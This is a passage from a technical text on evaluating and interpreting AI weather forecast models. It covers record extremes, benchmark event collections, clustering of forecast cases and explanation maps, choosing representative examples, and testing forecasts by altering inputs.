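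The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature went past the previous record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data for that location. The pattern was similar across regions and seasons, although heat records have different physical causes in different places. On this interpretation, the networks learned a range of plausible values for each location and have difficulty forecasting values outside it.

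### Soft caps and averaged forecasts

Proportional growth has another possible explanation. Training on the squared error teaches a network to forecast the average outcome, and even a perfect forecast of that kind falls short on extreme observations, just as a perfect GREMLIN would underestimate the strongest echoes. If the values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and the forecast explains a share $\rho$ of their variance, the average shortfall at an observed value $y$ is

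$$(1-\rho)(y-\mu).$$

This shortfall also grows in proportion to how extreme the event is. With $\rho=0.9$, every extra degree of heat adds 0.1 degrees to the shortfall, whereas a hard cap would add the full degree. Because the growth is linear in both cases, a cap can be distinguished from ordinary averaging by the slope but not by the linearity.

The lead author of the record study then helped examine the scoring more closely. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer model, Aurora, on the records of 2022. It defined records in the same way and scored all four models against the ECMWF analyses that had supplied their starting conditions. An analysis is a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. The table gives the results for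 heat, pooled over lead times of one to ten days.

| | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heat records missed | 47% | 82% | 70% | 73% |
| Share of forecast records that did not occur | 65% | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Forecast records per 100 observed | 152 | 37 | 60 | 38 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES forecast 53 correctly and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora forecast 27 correctly and raised 11 false alarms. HRES missed 62% of wind records, and the AI models missed between 90% and 96%.

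On observed records alone, HRES generally has the smallest errors. At longer lead times, it does much worse than all three AI models on a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. This score is also biased, because it penalizes false alarms more than misses. If a forecast is one degree above the record and the observation is one degree below it, the penalty is three times as large as in the reverse case. Biegert and colleagues also applied a score that first recalibrates each model's forecasts statistically, and HRES no longer had a consistent lead. A separate breakdown of the weighted error showed that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about records, with Pangu-Weather's the least informative.

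Biegert and colleagues attribute the AI models' poor results on observed records to averaging. Averaging explains why the models miss so many records, but not why their errors are larger. A single run of even a perfect physics-based model contains random variations unrelated to those of the real weather. On record days, such a run would fall short by as much, on average, as the averaged forecast, and these variations would add to its error. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a single perfect run would have had a mean squared error of 2.79 on the highest 5% of observations, compared with 2.12 for the best possible forecast.

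So HRES must have some other advantage on record days. It forecasts too many heat records, which improves its score when only record days are evaluated. The reference data are also closely tied to HRES, and Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it slightly. The AI models may still have real difficulty extrapolating.

### Probabilistic forecasts of heat records

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same time that together give a probability. This avoids comparing averages with single runs. They tested the AI models WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 against the ECMWF ensemble on heat over land in 2022, at lead times of up to five days. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble statistically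 corrected for its usual errors.

| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Brier score improvement for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

On record days, the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble mean had a typical error of 2.8 to 4.1 °C, depending on the lead time, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the AI models and the corrected ensemble. A fairly simple correction removed most of the complete misses, so the physics-based model's forecasts evidently contained useful information about these records. The individual forecasts were too similar to one another, and most of the observations outside their range were warmer than all of them.

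Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, since they train on the same archive. Wessel and colleagues found that these models were no worse than the ECMWF ensemble at forecasting record heat, though they may still have such trouble. The test covers one year and one variable, so the question is open for cold and wind.

Wessel and colleagues also found that the set of records depends on the reference data. With the same thresholds, ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the ECMWF analyses have 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models were ahead again when scored against 5,778 weather stations, which neither model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score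 for records by 10% at three days and by 19% at three and a half days. Analysts inspecting individual records would do well to start with those that appear in both datasets or are confirmed by a nearby station.

### Storms withheld from training

A local record may not be new to a global network. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the same network forecasts both. Analysts can be surer that an event is unfamiliar if they retrain the network without any events of that type.

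Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* Gray swans are plausible extreme events that nobody has observed. Sun and colleagues experimented with FourCastNet, a global AI model from 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues, it forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such extreme ones. This suggests that the network learned how intense cyclones can become mainly from intense examples, rather than by inferring it from weaker ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) make artificial gray swans by slightly altering the starting conditions of real hurricanes.

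Zhang and colleagues also cite a counterexample in which GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the event resembled past extremes in other regions. A network may therefore successfully forecast an event that is new to one place but fail on a type of event that is new everywhere. Lists of local records include both kinds of event, and an analyst could separate them by checking whether the training data contain similar weather elsewhere.

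### Collections of named events

Developers of AI weather models have often illustrated their results with a storm they chose. *FourCastNet* (2022) presents Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to a category 5 hurricane within about 72 hours in October 2018. The network, which had not trained on data from that year, forecast the rapid fall in the storm's central pressure. The developers called for more rigorous studies, since one success is weak evidence that the network would forecast other hurricanes well.

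*Extreme Weather Bench* provides a shared list instead. It covers the years 2020 to 2024, which many AI models have not trained on. Its developers found candidates in US storm and damage databases, ECMWF's catalogue of severe events, reports of the World Meteorological Organization, the news, public lists such as those on Wikipedia, and research articles. They then set rules for what counts as an event:

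- **Heat waves** last at least three days in a row above the 85th percentile of temperature for the place and time of year. To set the boundaries, a program starts with a box around a chosen centre, such as Seattle, and extends each side by one degree at a time until fewer than half of the grid points along it qualify.
- **Freezes** last at least three days below both 0 °C and the 15th percentile.
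- **Severe-storm days** in the United States have large numbers of tornado, hail and wind reports. A day with severe storms only in Canada needs ten hail reports and one tornado report. In Australia, where reports are much sparser, two reports are enough.
- **Tropical cyclones** must reach land. The collection has 98, of varying strength.
- **Atmospheric rivers**, which are long, narrow bands of very moist air, must also reach land.

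Its developers tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS-Single. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only AIFS-Single beat HRES on peak temperature at every lead time. None of the AI models beat HRES on the warmest night, which matters because hot nights give people no chance to cool down. For tropical cyclones, the AI models mostly forecast central pressure at landfall better than HRES in the Western Hemisphere, but their wind errors were larger than HRES's throughout the Eastern Hemisphere.

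Other studies of single events have also had mixed results. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cited findings that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave. They concluded that the result often depends on the type of event and on which events are chosen.

Forecast performance in the European heatwave of July 2022 differed between nearby cities, so a study of London alone would have made the physics-based ECMWF ensemble look much worse than a study of Paris alone. Wessel and colleagues examined forecasts for midday on 19 July in London, Paris and Brussels, which all broke their 1979–2017 temperature records. In London, the temperature was above every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles kept a substantial probability near the true value. In Paris, all the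 models captured the event. In Brussels, the AI models at first forecast too much heat, and the ECMWF ensemble forecast too little throughout.

### Events chosen for their impact

People choose famous weather events after the fact, mostly for the harm they did, which depends on more than the weather. The Pacific Northwest heatwave killed people in an area where many homes have no air conditioning, and an equally extreme heatwave over empty land would probably not have become famous. A poor forecast can also make a disaster worse, and worse disasters are more likely to be chosen, so a list of famous events may contain a disproportionate number of failures by the models in use at the time. In that case, a newer model would look better than those models on the list even if it were no better overall.

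A fixed list prevents developers from picking flattering storms after they have the results. The list still favors harmful events, and it becomes less useful as models train on the years it covers. *Extreme Weather Bench* acknowledges that some recent models already train on those years and argues for keeping 2020 to 2024 out of training.

The collection also includes ordinary periods for comparison. The temperature cases are areas of more than 200,000 square kilometres where the temperature stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days. All the AI models beat HRES in these cases. The severe storm cases are days in the United States and Canada with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports. The AI models generally forecast too much severe weather on these days, which testing only on outbreaks would not have shown.

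The ordinary temperature periods are a weaker check because neither group includes days that nearly qualify as heat waves, such as two days at the 95th percentile. A network that exaggerates warm spells would raise most of its false alarms on those days. A closer comparison would pair each heat wave with a period in the same place and season that began with similar weather but did not become a heat wave.

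Scoring a whole period avoids having to choose events. Biegert and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues scored every land location over 2022 against thresholds fixed in advance, so a false alarm counts wherever it occurs. Zhang and colleagues instead selected the cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still had the smaller errors. This selection does not depend on what happened, but it drops every false alarm that HRES raised alone. There may be many of these, since there were 99 false alarms per 100 heat records in 2022.

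Zhang and colleagues' precision-recall curves are better evidence because they count false alarms. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind. They scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analyses. The comparison is fairest for heat, because the two datasets have similar numbers of heat records for 2020. But the analyses have more than six times as many wind records as ERA5, and high precision is easier to reach when the event is more common.

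## Clustering cases and choosing representatives

Analysts can define a heat record or a winter storm before they look at any forecasts. Many kinds of weather have no simple definition, although a meteorologist would recognize them on a map. A clustering algorithm groups similar cases without a definition, and the analyst then works out what the cases in each group have in common.

### Inputs, explanation maps and internal features

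The groups depend on what the algorithm compares. If it compares inputs, each group contains cases with similar weather. If it compares explanation maps, each group contains forecasts that relied on similar parts of the input. It can also compare internal features, the numbers that one of the network's later layers computes from the input. Each group then contains cases with similar internal features, even if the cases look quite different to a person.

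These three groupings can differ completely. The earlier network $y=5x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is lightning and $x_2$ is cloud coldness, is an example if we treat its output as its only internal feature.

| Storm | Lightning | Cloud coldness | LRP scores (lightning, cloud) | Internal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5, 3 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 0, 7 | 7 |

A and B have the most similar inputs, which differ by one unit of lightning. A and C have the most similar LRP maps, because both outputs came entirely from the cloud. B and C have the most similar internal features, at 8 and 7. An analyst who wants to know what kind of weather causes trouble should therefore cluster the inputs, while one who suspects that the network reaches its forecasts in several ways should cluster the explanation maps.

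### K-means and self-organizing maps

K-means is one of the simplest clustering methods. The analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. Pick $k$ cases at random as the first centres.
2. Assign every case to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the cases assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no case changes group.

The total squared distance between the cases and their centres never rises from one round to the next. The final groups can still depend on the random start, so analysts usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the smallest total.

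A self-organizing map also moves centres towards the cases, but it arranges the centres, called nodes, on a small grid and ties neighbouring nodes together:

1. Give each node a random pattern of the same size as an input.
2. For each case, find the node with the most similar pattern.
3. Move that node's pattern towards the case, and move the patterns of its neighbours on the grid by a smaller amount.
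4. Repeat many times, then assign every case to the node it resembles most.

In the batch version, which processes all the cases at once, the new pattern of node $k$ is a weighted average of the cases $x_i$:

$$w_k=\frac{\sum_i h(k,b_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i h(k,b_i)}$$

Here $b_i$ is the node closest to case $i$, and $h$ is largest at $k=b_i$ and shrinks with distance from $b_i$ on the grid. If $h$ were zero for every other node, the method would be k-means. Because $h$ is also nonzero for nearby nodes, neighbouring nodes come to resemble each other, which makes the finished grid easier to read than an unordered list of groups.

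### Good and bad forecasts in the same regime

*Insights from Machine Learning-Based Forecasts of Convective Hazards and Environments* (Mazurek, 2025) uses self-organizing maps to identify the weather in which a severe-storm forecasting system does well or badly. The system, from Colorado State University, forecasts the probabilities of tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind within 40 km of any place in the contiguous United States. It is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, rather than a neural network, but the method would be the same for either because the maps sort only the weather.

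The study covers 727 days in 2021 and 2022 and forecasts made 36 to 60 hours ahead. Mazurek gave the map each day's convective available potential energy (CAPE) and wind shear, taken from ERA5 at 2100 UTC and expressed as departures from normal for the time of year. CAPE measures how unstable the air is, and wind shear here is the change in wind between the ground and the 850-hPa level, about 1.5 km up. Mazurek then sorted the days into nine regimes on a three-by-three grid.

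For the analysis of the forecasts, Mazurek kept only the 381 days on which the system gave at least a 15% chance of hail or wind, or a 5% chance of a tornado, somewhere in the country. The results therefore concern hits and false alarms more than misses. The measure of success was the Brier skill score,

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{ref}}},$$

where BS is the forecast's Brier score and $\mathrm{BS}_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a forecast that always gives the long-term frequency for the place and date. A positive value means that the system did better than this reference. For each hazard, Mazurek called the top quarter of the daily scores the best forecasts and the bottom quarter the worst.

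One regime of 34 days had both the highest average score among the top quarter of hail forecasts and the lowest among the bottom quarter. This regime has little large-scale forcing, meaning that no strong trough or ridge was organizing the weather. For tornadoes, two regimes, with 33 and 76 days, had more than their share of both the best and the worst forecasts.

The system's successes in weakly forced weather rule out the simple explanation that it can't handle hail in that regime. An analyst who had looked only at the failures might have reached that conclusion. Several other explanations for the failures remain possible.

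One reason the same regime can produce both the best and the worst forecasts is that outcomes can vary in ways the system cannot predict. Suppose that on every day in a regime, the system gives a region a 15% chance of hail, and that the long-term frequency is 1%. Hail falls in 25% of the region on half of the days and in 5% on the other half. The forecast is right on average, and the input may contain nothing that distinguishes the two kinds of day, but its skill score is 0.19 on the first kind and −0.17 on the second. In Mazurek's data, hail forecasts that scored at least 0.051 were among the best and those that scored −0.127 or lower were among the worst, so this forecast would be among the best on the first kind of day and among the worst on the second. Mazurek did find far more storm reports on the days with the best forecasts than on those with the worst.

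The map received departures from normal, so a winter day and a summer day can belong to the same regime if both are unusually unstable for their season, even though the summer air holds far more energy. In the weakly forced regime, the best hail forecasts all came from spring and summer, while the worst came from every season. Splitting the regime by season might therefore explain part of the difference between the best and worst forecasts.

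Human forecasts for the same days help separate difficult weather from faults in the system. Mazurek scored the outlooks of the Storm Prediction Center, the US government's severe-storm forecasting office, in the same way. Its worst hail outlooks in the weakly forced regime also had low scores, which suggests that the weather itself was hard to predict. In the two regimes with mixed tornado results, the human outlooks were no more likely than elsewhere to be among the worst, so a fault in the system is more plausible there. The forecasters may also have had newer data, since in an example elsewhere in the dissertation their outlook came out more than 17 hours after the system's starting time.

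Some regimes are too small to support any conclusion. The regime with the highest average score for wind forecasts had only 16 days. Four of those days were in the top quarter, which is the number expected if the regime made no difference.

### Clustering explanation maps with SpRAy

Weather regimes group cases by the situation the network faces, but cases can also be grouped by how the network responds. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which does this by clustering LRP maps. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A network can likewise depend on a spurious cue, an input feature that is correlated with the right answer in the data but has no real connection with it.

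SpRAy has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every case of interest, for example for all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small size. This speeds up the clustering and makes it less sensitive to fine detail.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from step 3 to decide how many groups there are, and inspect the maps in each.

Spectral clustering begins with a network of links between similar maps. A common choice, which Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, is to link each map $h_i$ only to its nearest neighbours and to give each link the strength

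$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let $S$ be the table of all these strengths and $D$ a diagonal matrix with the sum of each map's strengths. The algorithm then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$L=I-D^{-1}S .$$

If the maps fall into several groups with no links between them, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. If the links between groups are weak, these eigenvalues are close to zero and the next ones are much larger. This jump is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of groups. The eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary method such as k-means can cluster.

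For example, suppose four maps form two pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 4 between maps from different pairs. With $\sigma=1$, and ignoring each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.002, 2.0 and 2.0. The jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups. The second eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs separate the pairs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. The clusters of maps for horse pictures showed four ways of recognizing a horse:

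- the horse and its rider;
- a source tag, the small line of text naming where the photograph came from, in upright pictures;
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- the same kind of source tag in wide pictures.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, and when they pasted it into a picture of a car, the answer changed from car to horse. This problem did not show up in the test scores. The classifier's average precision for horses was 80%, almost the same as the 82% of a neural network that relied on the animals themselves.

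The classifier with the tag problem was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, and the researchers could already see the tag in its individual LRP maps. SpRAy revealed a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They had made every picture square by filling the empty margins with repeated edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these margins were mostly plain blue sky, and one cluster of maps showed that the network was using them to recognize aeroplanes. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected the network's output.

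Clustering can reveal cases that an average would hide. In the earlier example of 100 tornado forecasts, SpRAy would probably group the 70 that depended on the hook echo and leave the other 30 scattered, because each depended on a different irrelevant spot. If all 30 depended on the same spot, such as a patch of false echo near one radar, they would form their own cluster. Deciding which clusters are a problem takes an expert who knows, for example, that a tag has nothing to do with horses or that a hook echo is related to tornadoes.

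The single type of tag formed two clusters because the method treats the same cue in different places as different, and the tag ended up in different places in upright and wide pictures. On weather maps, a network that always relies on the nearest cyclone could produce one cluster for cyclones off Iceland and another for cyclones off Norway. Centring each image on the storm, as Lagerquist and colleagues did for the tornado network, reduces this problem.

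Explanation maps from a deeper layer can also help. Delzer and Bender point out that two cues, such as colour and texture, may overlap in the image, so that no map over the pixels can separate them. Deeper layers often represent such cues in different feature maps. The analyst cannot read explanation maps from these layers directly, but can still look at the images in each cluster.

### Finding weak groups automatically

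Clusters of internal features can reveal weak groups, types of case on which a network does much worse than average. The simplest approach is to cluster the features and compute the error rate in each cluster. Other methods, such as Domino, published in 2022, take the network's errors into account while forming the groups. A basic version measures the distance between cases $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij}^2=\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2+\gamma\,(e_i-e_j)^2,$$

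where $f$ stands for a case's features and $e$ for its error. With $\gamma=0$, the errors play no part, and a small weak group may disappear inside a larger group of easy cases. With a very large $\gamma$, all the bad forecasts end up together whether or not they have anything else in common. Only a value in between gives a group that is both weak and uniform enough for a person to describe.

When there are many clusters, the network will seem to forecast a few of them poorly just by chance, as with scores by hour or grid cell. This is even more likely if the errors were used to form the clusters. The analyst therefore needs to describe the suspected weakness in words, such as "small storms far from the nearest radar", and check the error rate on new cases that fit the description. The description may also be wrong, because people tend to overlook a shared cue they did not expect.

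Very small groups are hard to find. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on image datasets with a strong spurious cue. In one of them, a classifier had to recognize smiling faces, and 98% of the smiling faces carried a bold watermark while 98% of the others carried a faint one. Only eight of the 800 training images showed a smile with a faint watermark. Four of the methods they compared for correcting such a classifier need each image's group, so they ran these methods once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy. They conclude that SpRAy struggles when the cues are complex or the groups very unequal in size.

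The links between neighbours probably cause some of this difficulty. If each map has links to its ten nearest neighbours, a map in a group of eight can link to only seven others in the group, so at least three of its links must lead outside. Fewer links per map would suit small groups better but could break large ones into pieces. Rare weather, such as tornadoes in January, raises the same problem.

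### How the settings change the clusters

The same cases can form different groups under different settings, so an analyst needs some evidence before treating a cluster as a real type of weather or a real strategy. In the example with four maps, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 5 while keeping the maps the same changes the eigenvalues to 0, 1.19, 1.40 and 1.40. The largest jump then comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

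The double penalty also affects distances computed point by point, so a map of a storm can be further from a map of the same storm shifted by 10 km than from an empty map. Shrinking the maps, as in the second step of SpRAy, reduces the effect of such shifts.

The regimes also depend on the choice of variables. Mazurek trained a second map with the wind shear up to the 500-hPa level, about 5.5 km, in place of the shear up to 850 hPa. Several regimes appeared in both versions, but some had no clear counterpart. One regime in the first version, with low pressure surfaces over both the Mid-Atlantic states and the northern Intermountain West, was absent from the second. A finding about forecast skill is more credible if it concerns a regime that appears in both. Adding more variables, such as moisture, made the regimes less distinct in informal tests.

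No formula determines the number of groups. Mazurek chose nine as a compromise, because more nodes would have produced near duplicates and fewer would have blended different situations. Mazurek used two scores to help choose the other settings. The quantization error is the average distance between a case and its node, and the topographic error is the share of cases whose two closest nodes are not neighbours on the grid. Changing the random starting values barely affected either score. But these scores measure how well the map represents the weather, and a map can represent the weather well without separating good forecasts from bad ones.

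SpRAy also leaves some of the decision to the analyst. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports that Lapuschkin and colleagues read the cluster structure from the eigenvalues by hand. The paper extends the method to larger datasets by plotting the eigenvector coordinates in two dimensions, using methods such as t-SNE that try to keep similar cases close together. An analyst can then look for clumps without first fixing their number. These plots help find candidates, but the distances between clumps and their apparent sizes can be misleading.

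Analysts can check a group by repeating the clustering with a slightly different number of groups, a different distance measure and a random half of the cases. If the same storms keep ending up together, the group does not depend on one particular setting.

### Choosing a few cases to show

Even a well-formed cluster may have hundreds of members, and an analyst has time to study only a few. Random picks tend to repeat the most common kinds of case. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, instead chooses cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. It builds on LIME, which explains one forecast by fitting a simple model, with a weight for each feature, to the network's outputs for altered versions of the input.

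Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the weight of feature $j$ in case $i$, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature and the coverage of a set of cases $V$ are

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},\qquad c(V)=\sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in V} I_j .$$

A feature counts towards the coverage once, as soon as any chosen case uses it. The table shows invented weights for four storms.

| Storm | Rotation | Core reflectivity | Humidity | False echo |
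|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Importance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Finding the best set by trying every combination soon becomes impossible, so SP-LIME is greedy and adds one case at a time, always the one that raises the coverage most:

1. Alone, the storms cover 7, 4, 6 and 1. Choose A.
2. B would add nothing, because A already covers rotation. C would add 2 for humidity, and D would add 1. Choose C, which brings the coverage to 9.
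3. If there is room for a third case, choose D, which brings it to 10.

The two storms with the largest total weights, A and B, together cover only 7. For any coverage function of this kind, the greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. Storm D comes last because only one forecast uses the false echo, and with a small weight, so an analyst with time for two storms would miss the feature they would most want to know about. The square root helps a little by making rotation four times as important as the false echo instead of 16 times. The method also needs a short list of features. In an explanation map with thousands of pixels, nearly every score differs from zero, so a single case would appear to cover almost everything.

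Been Kim and colleagues, also in 2016, proposed a method that chooses two kinds of case. Prototypes are typical cases that together resemble the whole dataset. Criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly. The method uses a similarity $k(x,x')$ between cases, which the analyst chooses. For $n$ cases $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, the mismatch at any case $x$ is

$$g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j).$$

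The first term is the average similarity of $x$ to the data, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. The method chooses prototypes that keep the overall mismatch small, then picks the cases where $g$ is furthest from zero as criticisms.

Suppose there are ten storms: six in lines, three supercells and one winter storm. Let the similarity be 1 for two storms of the same type and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two storms in lines and one supercell, because this comes closest to the proportions in the data. The mismatch for each type is its share of the data minus its share of the prototypes, which is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 for the storms in lines, 0.3 − 0.33 = −0.03 for the supercells and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the winter storm. The winter storm has the largest mismatch, so it becomes the criticism. An analyst who saw only the prototypes would not know that the set contains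 a winter storm.

Criticisms resemble cases with high novelty scores, but they are compared with the displayed prototypes rather than the training data. A criticism can be an ordinary storm from a small group, and the network may have forecast it well.

### Finding similar past cases

Forecasters often want examples related to the current storm rather than a summary of a whole dataset. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool for this purpose, built with experts from the Korean weather service. The tool works with a network that forecasts rain over Korea one to six hours ahead from radar images. For any area of rain, it finds the three past cases with the most similar features inside the network and suggests which mechanisms produced the rain, such as a stationary front or a typhoon.

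The network computes about 1.7 million features for each input, which makes a full comparison slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained 63 simple classifiers on these features, one for each labelled rainfall type or property, and used them to identify the features that best distinguish each one. For a new case, the tool finds the most probable mechanisms and compares it with past cases only on the features that matter for those mechanisms.

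In one example, the new case was a long east–west band of heavy summer rain. The three matches were also bands, and the classifiers linked them to the same mechanisms, a stationary front and the edge of the North Pacific High. Matches can differ from the new case in shape or intensity because the comparison uses the features rather than the radar image.

The closest match to any storm is usually the same storm an hour earlier, which doesn't help a forecaster. Kim and colleagues first tried to avoid this by dividing each distance by the square of the time between the cases. The search took about 130 seconds and found much poorer matches, probably because a case ten times as far away in time has its distance divided by a number 100 times as large, so it can be far less similar and still rank first. Their final rule removes cases that are too close in time, for example less than a month apart.

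Kim and colleagues evaluated the search using mechanism labels from forecasters' reports and other sources. Precision is the share of matches with the correct label.

| Features compared | Time per search | Precision, first 3 | Precision, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8 s | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 300 from a standard reduction method | 2.6 s | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 300 chosen by mechanism | 1.5 s | 0.47 | 0.19 |
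| 1,000 chosen by mechanism | 2.7 s | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Choosing 300 features by mechanism cut the search time by more than three quarters with almost no loss of precision among the first three matches. On average, 1.4 of those three had the correct label. The next seven included only about half a correct match on average, so showing more cases would mostly have added wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose to show three cases after interviewing users. The reported spread around the precision values is as high as 0.18, so it is unclear whether 1,000 features are better than 300.

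The labels are an imperfect standard, because about a quarter of the 7,343 labelled samples got theirs from earlier studies that had clustered rainfall with self-organizing maps, k-means or a similar method. For these samples, a correct match partly means agreement with another algorithm's groups. Precision also measures only whether the matches share a mechanism, not whether seeing them helps forecasters judge when the network is wrong. Showing the forecast and the outcome for each match would give forecasters some evidence, since a network that overestimated the rain in all three matches may be doing so again.

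Kim and colleagues also used the classifiers to look for weaknesses in the network. Melting snow returns a strong radar echo, known as a bright band, that makes rain look heavier than it is. The classifiers labelled bright-band cases as convective rain with nearly 100% probability, which the researchers take as a sign that the network may overestimate rain in those cases. The classifiers were much less certain about drizzle and other light rain, which the researchers attribute to the network representing light rain poorly. The evidence for light rain is indirect, because a classifier can also be uncertain when its own training examples are few or inconsistent. The bright-band evidence is also indirect, because there were too few examples to train a bright-band classifier and the correct label was therefore not among the choices.

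## Changing real inputs to test what a forecast depended on

Analysts who rank, group or cluster cases compare storms that differ in many ways at once. For example, storms with lightning also tend to have colder cloud tops. If GREMLIN estimates stronger echoes for these storms, the comparison cannot show whether it responded to the lightning or the cloud. Changing only the lightning in a single storm isolates its effect on the estimate.

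An explanation map can only suggest the answer, but an analyst who changes the input can run the network again and measure the effect directly. If $x$ is the original case, $x'$ the altered one and $f$ the network, the effect is

$$\Delta=f(x')-f(x).$$

If altering input values clearly changes the output, the output depends on those values in this case and for a change of this size. The network may treat other storms differently, and the atmosphere may not respond to the change as the network does. Because the altered storm never existed, the analyst can measure how far the output moved but has no observations to check whether the new output is right.

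### Erasing GREMLIN's lightning

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn used LRP maps of many scenes to form a hypothesis about GREMLIN. Strong lightning near a pixel seems to take priority, and the relevance in the infrared channels often shifts towards it too. Without lightning nearby, the network seems to rely on cold cloud and cloud edges. If neither is present, it estimates almost no echo. They propose testing this hypothesis by erasing the lightning channel but do not report a result.

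If they are right, erasing the lightning should change the estimates close to the flashes. It should also move the relevance in the infrared channels away from where the flashes were and towards the cloud edges. The second prediction is the stricter test, because almost any network that uses lightning would pass the first. The estimate for a pixel with no lightning in its input window cannot change, so a change there would point to a software error.

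Erasing a cue such as lightning tests whether the network needed it. If a scene has no lightning, the analyst can paste some in from another storm to test whether it is enough to change the network's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both kinds of change with the source tag found in the horse pictures.

### Choosing the replacement values

A network needs a number for every input, so erasing a value means replacing it with another. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. For example, the earlier network $y=5x_1+x_2$ gives an output of 8 for a storm with lightning $x_1=1$ and cloud coldness $x_2=3$. Suppose lightning averages 0.2 over all storms and 0.6 over storms with cloud as cold as this storm's.

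| Replacement for the lightning | New value | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | What if this storm had no lightning? |
| Average of all storms | 0.2 | 4 | What if it had an average amount? |
| Random number from 0 to 2 | 1 on average | 3 to 13, 8 on average | How far can meaningless lightning values move the output? |
| Values from other storms | 0.2 on average | 4 on average | What would the output be, on average, if the lightning had no link to this storm? |
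| Values from storms with equally cold cloud | 0.6 on average | 6 on average | How much does this storm's lightning add to what its cloud already suggests? |

The drop in average output ranges from 0 to 5 across the rows, and each value is the correct answer to a different question. The second and fourth rows agree only because this network is linear. In a real network, the output for an average map can differ greatly from the average output for many real maps.

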